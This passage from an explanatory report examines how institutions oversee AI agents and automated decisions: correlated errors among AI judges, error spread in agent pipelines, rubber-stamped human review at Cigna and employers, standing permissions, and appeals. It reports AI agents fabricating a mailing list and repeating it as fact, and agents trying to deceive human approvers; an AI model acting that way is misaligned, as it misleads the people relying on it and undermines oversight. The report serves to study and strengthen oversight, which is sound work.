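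A correlation of about 0.5 between errors is realistic for strong models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using models from different companies didn't help much, since errors across the six leading models tested were about as correlated between companies as within one.

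Researchers often convert such correlations into a number of independent votes, using the formula *n/(1+(n−1)r)* for *n* judges with average correlation *r*. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. With an average correlation of 0.39, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 per cent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong in 9 per cent of cases. (Kohli counted as correct whatever most of 100 people had answered, and some of the sentences are ambiguous, so a few of these errors may be defensible readings.)

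The same pattern appears with legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, so the vote sometimes overruled models that had the correct answer. An agency that uses several agents to check claims should therefore look into a claim when any one of them objects, as it should with several human reviewers.

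Better models may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. When the researchers used models to judge other models, the judges marked wrong answers as right if they would have made the same mistake, and so overrated models less accurate than themselves.

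A panel of AI judges can still outperform a single judge. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges to check product data. Together, the 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but they outperformed every individual judge. Error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a model from a new family contributed more than adding a new prompt. Hossain and colleagues found an even lower correlation, 0.07, between leading models and small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the panel's equivalent number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but accuracy on the same questions rose only from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent.

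Song (2026) tested whether adding a second model improves review in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, which contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, was no better than having the first model check itself.

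Even the best pair in this comparison missed more than 40 per cent of the errors, so the agency shouldn't assume an 80 per cent catch rate. It also can't rely on tests with artificial mistakes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that a checker can be excellent on random errors and still miss those its partner tends to make. The agency would have to collect wrong decisions its own agents have actually made and test the checkers on them.

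Suppose the two checking agents each catch 80 per cent of errors and wrongly object to 3 per cent of correct decisions, with a correlation of 0.5 both in the errors they catch and in the correct decisions they object to. A single checker would object to about 69 claims a day, 40 of them wrongly decided. With two checkers, at least one would object to about 86 claims, 44 of them wrongly decided. The second checker therefore adds about 18 reviews and finds 4 more errors. This is still a much better use of the reviewers' time than reading 18 random claims, which would contain about one error. If the checkers were independent, the second would find 8 more errors.

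### How one error spreads

These correlations describe agents that judge separately. In a pipeline, agents also read each other's work, so one agent's mistake becomes the next one's starting point. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, studied chains in which a planner proposes an answer, an executor works it out and a critic can revise it. According to Reid and colleagues, a flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure in these chains, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

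A structured format for handoffs helped in some of Barrak's tests. It raised the accuracy of a chain of three Claude agents from 61 to 98 per cent on programming questions, but no chain gained more than 4 percentage points on logic questions.

The arrangement of the agents affects how far an error spreads. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains, an error in a pipeline may corrupt every later step. An agent that coordinates several others can contain an error by comparing their results with independent evidence, but it can also give them all the same false premise. When agents share files, an unsupported claim can spread each time an agent reads it, unless its source and status stay attached.

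Agents can then repeat the claim until they appear to agree on it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this much like an infection, in which an error spreads if agents adopt it from one another faster than they drop it. An agent can adopt an error without repeating it, by reaching a conclusion that depends on it. Larger models are not necessarily more resistant. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that large models agreed almost completely and hardly ever corrected errors, while small ones stayed more independent.

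One example comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a group chat and files. In 2025, four of its agents were organising an event in San Francisco. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* recounts that OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file and named it as if it were an export of the list. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, although several people repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with a list of the agents and the helpdesk.

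The invented claim spread through an instruction, a shared file and the agents' memories, where the agents recorded it as fact. Using models from different companies did not stop it. Reid and colleagues recommend marking shared material, which would have shown that the file had no source. Nothing important depended on the list, but a resignation that never happened could spread through the benefits agency in the same way.

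Agents that check other agents' work can pass on such errors instead of stopping them. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a six-step supply chain in which an agent handled each step and filed a report, and planted a fault in one of the first five steps. A separate model, the auditor, had to identify the step where the fault entered. When the agents ran on GPT-4.1 Mini, there were 59.5 per cent of faulty cases in which no agent named the right step. In those cases, the auditor found the right step only 4.1 per cent of the time from the reports, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. It found the step 60.3 per cent of the time from the original documents.

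Most of the loss in the auditor's accuracy came from one phrase in each report, where the agent stated the suspected origin of the fault. When Arslan deleted that phrase and changed nothing else, the auditor's accuracy rose from 4.1 to 45.2 per cent in cases where the agents had been wrong. Where they had been right, it fell from 70.5 to 55.7 per cent. The gain and the loss cancel out when the agents' suggestions are wrong about a quarter of the time. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were also more accurate as auditors without the wrong suggestions, by 8.5 to 39 percentage points.

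If an agency's agents are right 95 per cent of the time, a checking agent can only improve the other 5 per cent, so average accuracy is the wrong target for it. By the arithmetic above, showing it the other agents' conclusions would raise average accuracy, but hiding them would probably cause fewer missed errors, which cost claimants money, and more false objections, which take up reviewers' time. The checking agent should at least read the payslip and write down the monthly earnings before it receives the assessment agent's conclusion.

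Arslan's auditor also repeated false alarms. When there was no fault and no agent reported one, it correctly accused nobody in all 7,996 cases. When an agent wrongly reported a fault, the auditor named an innocent party in 34 or 63 per cent of cases, depending on the model behind the agents. The supply chain was simulated, but the setup resembles many real audits, in which the auditor sees only what others have written about a case.

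### Peer oversight

An institution can also divide control among the agents so that none can cause harm alone. Mohsen and Naumov (2026) formalize this idea in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*. They call an agent responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point on the way to it, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. A process has "peer *k*-oversight" if every harmful outcome has at least *k* responsible agents.

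Their example has six factories and three lakes. Each factory in turn must dump its waste into one of two lakes, and each lake is within reach of four factories. The fish in a lake die if all four dump there. If one AI agent controls every factory, a single faulty agent can kill the fish. If one agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three, either agent can protect the fish by putting one load into each lake. The other agent can then add at most two loads to any lake, for a total of three, which the fish survive. The fish die only if both agents fail, so the process has two-oversight.

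Mohsen and Naumov prove that whenever *k*-oversight is possible, *k* agents are enough to achieve it. They give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable division of control or shows that none exists. Two-oversight protects against one rogue agent, and three-oversight protects against two that collude.

To catch wrong refusals, the benefits agency could let either the assessment agent or the checking agent send any claim to a person before a letter goes out. A wrong refusal would then go out without human review only if neither agent sent it to a person.

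The guarantee holds only if the designers know all possible steps and harmful outcomes in advance. More importantly, a "responsible" agent has the power to prevent harm but may not notice that it should. If both agents misread the same payslip, neither stops the refusal, although each could have. The definition also ignores how much work prevention takes. An agent that sent all 1,000 claims for human review would count as having a perfect strategy, although the four reviewers could never read them all. Peer oversight is therefore more useful against one faulty or malicious agent than against a mistake that all the agents make.

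### What is left for the human reviewer

With two checking agents, reviewers would spend most of their day on disputed claims. Of the 86 claims, 44 contain errors, and reviewers with a 60 per cent catch rate would correct about 26 of them. About 24 wrong decisions would still go out, compared with 38 under the confidence threshold. Reviewers would have seen 18 of those 24 and missed the error, so a better screen or more time per claim would help more than a third checking agent. Showing reviewers how many agents voted each way would add little, since the votes are not independent.

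The claims on which the agents agree also need some human review, because mistakes the agents share end up there. The reviewers have time for 10 more claims a day, which they could draw at random from the 914 that neither checker objected to. Those 914 contain 6 errors, so a month's sample of 200 would turn up one or two, too few to measure the error rate precisely. But if the factory's severance agreement misled all the agents and made 5 per cent of the agreed decisions wrong, the sample would contain about ten errors. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted answers to estimate how accurate each judge is and which mistakes the judges share.

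People also have to decide how much authority each checking agent gets. The agency might let its checking agent send any claim to a reviewer, but correct a recorded amount only when ordinary software finds the corrected amount and its label on the original page. It might never let the agent change an award to a refusal, because the claimant would lose money without a person looking at the case. Before extending these powers, the agency should test how many correct decisions the checking agent changes to wrong ones, as well as how many errors it finds.

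Relying on checking agents alone would be a mistake even if they did well in such tests. Suppose 20 of the day's 50 errors begin with a misread document, and the checking agents see only the extracted record. They would miss all 20, and adding more agents with the same record would not help. The agency also has to repeat its tests whenever it changes a model. A new assessment agent may make fewer errors than the old one, but if it comes from the same model family as the checking agent, the checking agent may miss a larger share of them.

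## Decisions that take effect without real review

A refusal can carry a reviewer's name even if nobody read the file. The invented agency would then have a record of human review for all 96 selected claims, but it would catch no errors in the ones its reviewers clicked through without reading. This can happen in at least six ways.

| Practice | Who gains | Trace it leaves | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
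| Calling the system "decision support" | The institution, which avoids the duties that come with automated decisions | Final decisions that nearly always match the system's output | Judging the system by what staff do with its output |
| Filtering cases out before a person sees any | Staff, who get a shorter list | More cases received than cases reviewed | Counting cases at every stage and sampling the discarded ones |
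| Batch sign-off | The institution, which can refuse cases almost for free | Dozens of decisions by one person in the same minute | Removing the bulk button for refusals |
| Approval when time runs out | Managers who have deadlines to meet | Decisions dated exactly at the deadline | A rule that no refusal takes effect through silence |
| Splitting an action into small parts | Anyone whose targets reward speed | Clusters of amounts just under the review threshold | A threshold that applies to the total per person |
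| Standing permissions | The reviewer, who gets fewer interruptions | A rule in the settings, often nothing in the case file | Narrow rules that expire |

### Decision support in name only

The ICO talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about software that scores job applicants. Its report, *Recruitment rewired*, concludes that many of them were probably making solely automated decisions. Most of the employers thought they were not, and called the software decision support, because their hiring managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and picked the candidates for the next round by hand.

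The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* includes a case study in which a hiring tool marks each candidate red, amber or green and gives the manager a copy of the candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated. The same manager using the same tool can therefore make a human decision about some applicants and rubber-stamp the software's decision about others. An auditor who examined only the files of successful applicants would miss the rejections that were barely reviewed.

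According to the ICO's *Key findings*, employers who wrongly believed that they made no automated decisions had not set up the safeguards that the law requires for such decisions. Rejected applicants therefore got neither a proper review by a person nor clear notice that software had made the decision. Many employers did have ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision, which the ICO considers a good basis to build on.

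The volume of applications explains much of this. One company in the report receives around 10,000 applications for 100 places. Reading each for ten minutes would take almost 1,700 hours, about a year's work for one person. Employers buy the software to avoid this work. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff by Zinc, a background-checking firm, in which 37 per cent said they automated rejections entirely.

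The ICO looked at employers' processes and not at what happened to applicants, so its evidence does not show how many suitable people the software turned away. The ICO did not audit the employers, who took part voluntarily and may be more careful than others.

When a system filters cases, human reviewers never see the ones it rejects. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) warns applicants that they may be rejected for scoring below a set threshold before a recruiter can review their application. Some employers also begin with yes-or-no "kill questions", for example about the right to work in the UK or a required skill. The ICO treats these as fixed rules rather than decisions, so the safeguards for automated decisions don't cover an applicant who is rejected for answering "no" about a certificate she will receive next week.

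When an earlier agent filters out cases, it is hard for human reviewers to notice, because they review every case that reaches them. Comparing totals can reveal the missing cases. If the benefits agency receives 1,000 claims and can account for only 960 awards and refusals, an earlier agent has disposed of the other 40. Reading ten of those a week would take a reviewer two and a half hours.

### Cigna's batches

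In 2023 ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, reported with The Capitol Forum that doctors at the health insurer Cigna were signing refusals in batches. A system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for particular illnesses. Claims that didn't match went to a medical director, a doctor on the insurer's staff. Many states require such a doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Former employees said that the doctors never opened the patient's file, and one said that it took ten seconds to process 50 claims.

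Cigna's documents recorded more than 300,000 refused claims in two months of 2022. Doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, enough to occupy more than 70 doctors full-time for those two months. The evidence came from monthly scorecards on which Cigna counted each doctor's cases. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in the same period.

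According to Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, reviewing a claim properly could cost more than the few hundred dollars at stake, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without looking at them. Refusing claims in batches cost almost nothing. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would lead it to refuse about 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Cigna had never carefully reviewed claims for tests like this one, but the system let it refuse some of them unread, where before it had paid them. It expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal against a PxDx refusal.

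Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, denied that doctors reject claims without examining them, and said nobody loses care, since the review comes after the treatment. The patient can still be billed. In court, Cigna called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Cigna also says that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, according to Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*.

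Six patients sued Cigna, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of their case go ahead. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors operated the system. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It found that the wording of the plan does not let an algorithm make the decision just because a doctor "pushes the button" at the end.

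The judge decided only whether the accusations, if true, would amount to a breach. He or she also dismissed every claim for unpaid benefits, because the patients had not pointed to plan terms that covered their treatment. Three of the six could not challenge PxDx because Cigna had submitted evidence that their claims never went through it, and they had no evidence to rebut this. Cigna (2025) has since denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". In October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million people, according to Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*.

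The three failed challenges point to a general weakness, which is that batch sign-off leaves excellent records but the insurer holds them. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that patients find it hard to prove an algorithm handled their claim when the insurer denies using one. A law could give patients some of this evidence by requiring each refusal letter to state whether the doctor opened the file and for how long.

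Lawmakers have so far concentrated on who must review a refusal and how. Since January 2024, private plans under Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people, have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. A physician or another suitable professional must review these decisions, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Seven states passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026, bringing the total to more than a dozen, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026).

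The wording of these state measures affects whether reviewers can approve decisions in batches. The Colorado General Assembly bars insurers from refusing care on medical grounds based solely on an AI system's output, without "human review and approval" by a competent clinician. An insurer might argue that clicking to approve a batch counts as both review and approval. Washington requires reviewers to evaluate each patient's clinical history, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*, so they have to open each file. An Oklahoma bill would require human review but not independent judgement, according to Mondaq's *State legislatures consider oversight of artificial intelligence in health insurance decisions*, so it would do little to prevent rubber-stamping.

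The strictest text comes from the Arizona Legislature. Since July 2026 a medical director there has had to review each such refusal individually, exercise independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on recommendations "from any other source". Because that wording covers any source, an insurer gains nothing by saying its system isn't AI. KFF Health News' *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance* reports that Cigna's chief executive told Congress in 2026 that AI is "never used for a denial". This could be true if PxDx is just a list that software checks claims against, and a law that covers only artificial intelligence might then not apply to it, though the patient's position would be the same. Even under Arizona's wording, an inspector would need the logs to tell whether the medical director had exercised judgement or just clicked to approve the refusal.

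### When nobody answers in time

Suppose the benefits agency adds a rule that a selected decision takes effect if no reviewer has opened it within two days. The rule does no harm while the reviewers keep up. But if the threshold begins to select 120 claims a day and the reviewers can read only 96, the queue grows until it is two days long, and from then on 24 decisions a day take effect unread. If these are wrong as often as the agency's other selected decisions, about five of the 24 are wrong, and the reviewers would have corrected three of those.

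Those 24 claims go unreviewed without anyone deciding to skip them. Reviewers who are short of time may also leave the difficult files for last, in which case the decisions that most needed a person's review take effect when the time limit expires. If the software records the outcome as "approved", the agency's statistics will show 120 reviews a day from a team that can do 96.

Blocking everything that times out, as the SARC framework proposes, would delay correct awards. The agency could instead treat awards and refusals differently. If an award timed out, the agency would pay it provisionally and promise not to reclaim the money if a later review found an honest mistake. If a refusal timed out, it would stay on hold, and the claimant would get interim payments after a week. These payments are meant to make delay expensive for the agency, because under the original rule only claimants suffered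 from the shortage of reviewers. The software should also record cases that time out as "expired unread" and report the number every week to someone outside the claims department.

### Actions that stay under the threshold

A review threshold can encourage actions that fall just below it. Suppose a person must approve any recovery of overpaid benefit above €1,000. A claimant supposedly owes €2,700, and the agents recover it as three separate monthly debts of €900. No one reviews any of them, although the claimant loses as much as in a single recovery that would have needed approval.

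This may happen without bad intent. The payroll data arrive monthly, so a developer may have found it natural to create one debt per month. A manager whose targets depend on fast recovery has little reason to object. Ordinary software can prevent the problem by adding up all recoveries from one person over a period such as a year and comparing the total with the threshold. An investigator can also plot the amounts. Many debts between €900 and €1,000, with few just above, would be suspicious.

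Splitting a decision by type of action is harder to detect. One agent suspends a payment "pending documents", a second requests the documents, and a third closes the claim when no answer arrives. The agency's rules may classify each step as routine administration and require a person only for a "refusal", so the claimant can lose the benefit without human review. Adding up amounts doesn't help, because none of the three steps involves an amount. The agency would have to base the trigger for review on what happens to the claimant, so that any sequence of steps that stops someone's money for more than two weeks goes to a reviewer.

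### Permission once and for all

A programmer who works with an AI agent can approve a single command or create a rule that approves all similar commands in future. According to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users of Claude Code had created a rule allowing shell commands by June 2026. Shell commands are typed instructions that run programs and change files. Five per cent allowed any shell command. Another 43 per cent allowed anything run through a general tool such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

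Users also delegate more as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic analysis in which new users let the agent act without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its work steps compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

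That exchange may make sense for a programmer who is watching the screen and can undo a mistake, but a user who starts the agent and leaves has given up approval and got nothing in return. It is also unclear how much protection the rules removed, because testers in Anthropic's 1,053-person study rarely stopped the dangerous command even when prompted.

The figures describe programmers, many of whom risk only their own work, so they can't be used to predict how often benefits staff would do the same. But benefits staff would face a similar temptation. After 40 correct payslips from one supermarket chain, a reviewer might tell the system to accept that employer's payslips without asking again. If the chain changes its layout a year later and prints the year-to-date total where the monthly pay used to be, the permission still applies, and the reviewer who created it may have left.

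Anthropic addresses this by suspending the broadest rules while its automatic checker is active, so the commands they cover are still checked. The rules return when the user switches to another mode. The agency could go further and let every standing permission lapse after three months, or as soon as the form it covers changes. Each claim approved this way should also carry the name of the rule instead of a person's name.

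### Evasion and drift

Cigna designed its system deliberately. A former executive who helped conceive it told ProPublica that the planners thought it might fall into a legal grey zone, and that the legal department approved it. When Cigna considered the nerve test, it acknowledged in a presentation that the refusals would create "a negative customer experience".

Most of the employers in the ICO's report seem to have believed what they said about human involvement. Programmers who click "don't ask again" do so because they are tired of the question, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue, not because they want to abolish oversight.

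Small exemptions can gradually remove as much review as a deliberate plan. Suppose the benefits agency exempts small awards from review in January, familiar employers in April, renewals in July and any claim that has waited two days in October. Each change has a good reason and removes a quarter of the remaining reviews. By the end of the year, the reviewers read 30 claims a day instead of 96. Nobody proposed cutting human review by two thirds, and a manager who compares each quarter with the one before will see only modest changes. The agency should compare its current practice with the arrangement it originally justified, and one person should have to sign off on the whole difference.

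An investigator can look for a document or meeting that shows someone foresaw the effect and went ahead. If there is one, the institution needs outside inspection and penalties, because an internal reminder will not change a practice that managers chose. If there is none, expiry dates and yearly comparisons may be enough. An unintended practice can also become deliberate. An employer that reads the ICO's findings, recognises that they apply to its own dashboard and carries on can no longer claim it misunderstood.

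Deception can come from AI agents as well as staff. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published after tests in July 2026, reports that AI agents have tried to deceive human approvers. The agency should therefore use ordinary software to record who approved what, and give the agents no means of editing that record.

### Dropping review openly

Some reviews should be dropped. Under the costs assumed earlier for the agency, reviewing a claim with less than about a 1.6 per cent chance of error does more harm than good, even if the reviewer's time is free. Muney made a similar case for PxDx, arguing that individual review would require hiring many more doctors and that everyone benefits when insurers stop paying for unneeded care. Anthropic argues that a duty to approve every agent action would add friction without necessarily adding safety.

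These arguments support less review, but they don't justify having someone sign a decision without reading the file. If Cigna's list is accurate enough to refuse claims by itself, the company could publish its error rate and ask lawmakers to allow automatic refusals. Where the law requires a doctor to review refusals, an insurer that finds review too expensive can still pay cheap claims without reviewing them, as Cigna once did. Colorado's law allows this, since it lets AI speed up approvals and requires a clinician only for refusals.

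The 2025 reform gives British employers a freer choice, and the ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) accepts that automation can help them handle large numbers of applications quickly and consistently. The company with 10,000 applications could openly let the software decide the first round, with the required safeguards, and have people review all the remaining applicants.

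The benefits agency could likewise announce that it issues small, routine awards without human review, except for a random sample, and have its reviewers otherwise concentrate on refusals. Ending the nominal reviews would save little time, because each is a click that takes about a second. The main change would be that the agency would have to tell claimants that software had made the decision and how they could contest it.

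## Review at the request of the person affected

An agency that lets software decide claims has to give claimants a way to object. In an appeal, the person affected chooses the case for review and often has information the agents lack. The woman with the misread payslip knows that she earned €480 in June, not €2,880, however confident the agents were. But she has to find out what went wrong, ask for a review and wait for the result, and people drop out at every step.

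### Notice and reasons

When the GDPR permits a solely automated decision on the basis of a contract or consent, Article 22(3) entitles the person affected to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A benefits agency would instead need a law authorising such decisions, and that law must contain suitable safeguards of its own. Article 22C of the UK GDPR lists four safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest the result.

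People who don't know that software decided their case can hardly use these rights. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* points out that an institution can read the law narrowly, treat its human reviewers as sufficient and tell people nothing about the automation. Outsiders then have almost no way to detect a breach. The payslip claimant could still use the ordinary benefits appeal, but she wouldn't know to ask whether anyone had opened her payslip.

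The next group drops out because the reasons they are given are too vague. A letter that says only "you earn too much" might convince her that she has misunderstood the rules. If it said "we recorded €2,880 as your pay for June", she would see the mistake immediately. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of the regulator's draft guidance, calls for an explanation of the individual decision rather than just a general description of the system, along with instructions for challenging the decision.

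In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how much explanation people can demand of an automated decision (C-203/22). An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The credit bureau has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, but it does not have to disclose the algorithm, as the title of CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* indicates. People must also be able to understand which of their data the bureau used and how, according to heise online's *ECJ*, a German news report.

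A company can't refuse to disclose information just by calling it a trade secret. It has to give the disputed material to a court or supervisory authority, which decides what the person may see, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains. The algorithm would be of little use to the payslip claimant, because the agents applied the correct €600 limit and she needs only the figure they applied it to.

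Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a separate right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also applies when a human took a meaningful part in making the decision. However, it gives no right to a new decision.

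Article 86 of the AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. The AI Omnibus did not change that date, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The amending text from the Council of the EU (2026) postpones three sections of Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the postponed sections include the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, which takes effect on 2 December 2027, so an agency could argue that it has no "high-risk" system to explain until then. A public authority with an older system whose design hasn't changed significantly might claim to have until August 2030. For now, the GDPR is a safer basis for a claim, provided the decision was solely automated.

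### The request and the fresh decision

Once she has the reasons, the claimant still has to ask for a review. Some people don't ask because they assume that the agency must be right. Others are too ill to write, or they find the letter after the deadline. An agency can help more of these people request a review by accepting appeals over the phone or through a link next to the disputed fact. The ICO advises institutions to make it quick and easy for people to give their side.

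The ICO distinguishes human involvement, which happens while the institution is making a decision, from human intervention, which the person affected requests afterwards. Spot checks don't count as intervention because that person doesn't request them. A reviewer who intervenes should meet mostly the same criteria as one involved beforehand, and should also consider any new evidence. The ICO's draft does not require the reviewer to be new to the case, but an agency should still choose one who is, since a caseworker who confirmed a refusal last week would have to admit a mistake to reverse it.

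The payslip claimant needs no new evidence, because the correct figure is already in her file. A claimant whom the agents wrongly recorded as having resigned may need a letter from a former employer, and if the employer doesn't answer, may give up or lose an appeal that should have succeeded.

Under the ICO's draft, the institution must act on a request within one month, and can take two more months if the case is complex or the person has made several requests. Some claimants will withdraw during that time because they have found work or borrowed money. If the reviewer reverses the refusal, the claimant gets her benefit and probably stops thinking about the misread payslip. Other claimants whose payslips the agents misread in the same way get nothing unless the agency looks for them.

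### Appeals against American health insurers

The best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans under Medicare. These plans often require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before it pays. The data don't separate denials by software from denials by staff, so they show how people use appeals but not how accurate the software is.

Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million prior authorisation requests in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the appealed denials. The share of denials appealed ranged from 1.6 per cent at Kaiser to 19.9 per cent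 at CVS.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a reversal rate of 67 per cent in Medicare Advantage for 2025. The apparent fall from the earlier 80.7 per cent may not be real, because the new figure covers only non-urgent requests to the six largest insurers, and KFF weighted it by enrolment. The analysis also covers Medicaid, which insures people on low incomes, and the federal marketplace for individual plans.

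| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, large insurers, 2025 | Not reported | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, large insurers, 2025 | Not reported | 47% |
| Federal marketplace plans, large insurers, 2025 | Not reported | 43% |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing | 18% | 95% |
| Medicare Advantage, inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% |
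| Medicare Advantage, long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% |

The last three rows come from investigations by the inspector general of the US health department, which KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises. The skilled nursing figures are from June 2024. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* found that the contractor naviHealth handled half of all requests for skilled nursing admission that month, and that insurers reversed 97 per cent of its denials on appeal. NaviHealth uses AI to examine patients' care needs, according to a news report that the Medicare Rights Center quotes. This doesn't establish that AI caused the denials.

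Insurers can reverse a denial for reasons other than a mistake in the original decision. Their trade association, AHIP, cites missing documents and other administrative causes in Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. An insurer that approves a treatment after receiving a missing scan may have handled the first request correctly given the evidence it had. The first decision would still count as wrong under the definition used for the benefits agency, which is based on the true facts.

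Insurers may also reverse denials for tactical reasons. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing that review hurts the plan's public quality rating. KFF suggests that an insurer which expects few appeals may prefer to deny freely and reverse the denials that are challenged. Medicaid managed care and the marketplace have no automatic outside review, which may help explain their lower reversal rates. Automatic referral also helps patients, because nobody drops out between the first appeal and the second.

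### Why the reversal rate isn't the error rate

The 80.7 per cent reversal rate covers only denials that people appealed. In 2024 about 472,000 denials led to an appeal, and insurers reversed about 380,000 of them. Nobody appealed against the other 3.6 million. People with a strong case, or a doctor who will write a supporting letter, are probably more likely to appeal, so the rate does not show that four out of five denials were wrong.

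Even if every reversal corrected a real mistake and every failed appeal deserved to fail, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9 per cent, if all the unappealed denials were right, to 98 per cent, if all of them were wrong. Both extremes are implausible, but the appeal figures alone can't narrow the range, and they contain no information about wrong approvals.

The benefits agency shows how far the two rates can diverge. Suppose that 300 of its 1,000 daily decisions are refusals. In 20 working days it issues 6,000 refusals, of which 500 are wrong, or 8.3 per cent. Let *w* be this share, *a* the share of wrong refusals that people appeal, *b* the share of correct refusals that they appeal, and *s* the share of justified appeals that succeed. If every unjustified appeal fails, the reversal rate is

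*s·w·a / (w·a + (1−w)·b)*

With *a* at 10 per cent and *s* at 80 per cent, there are 50 justified appeals in the month, and 40 succeed. The reversal rate then depends on how many people appeal against correct refusals:

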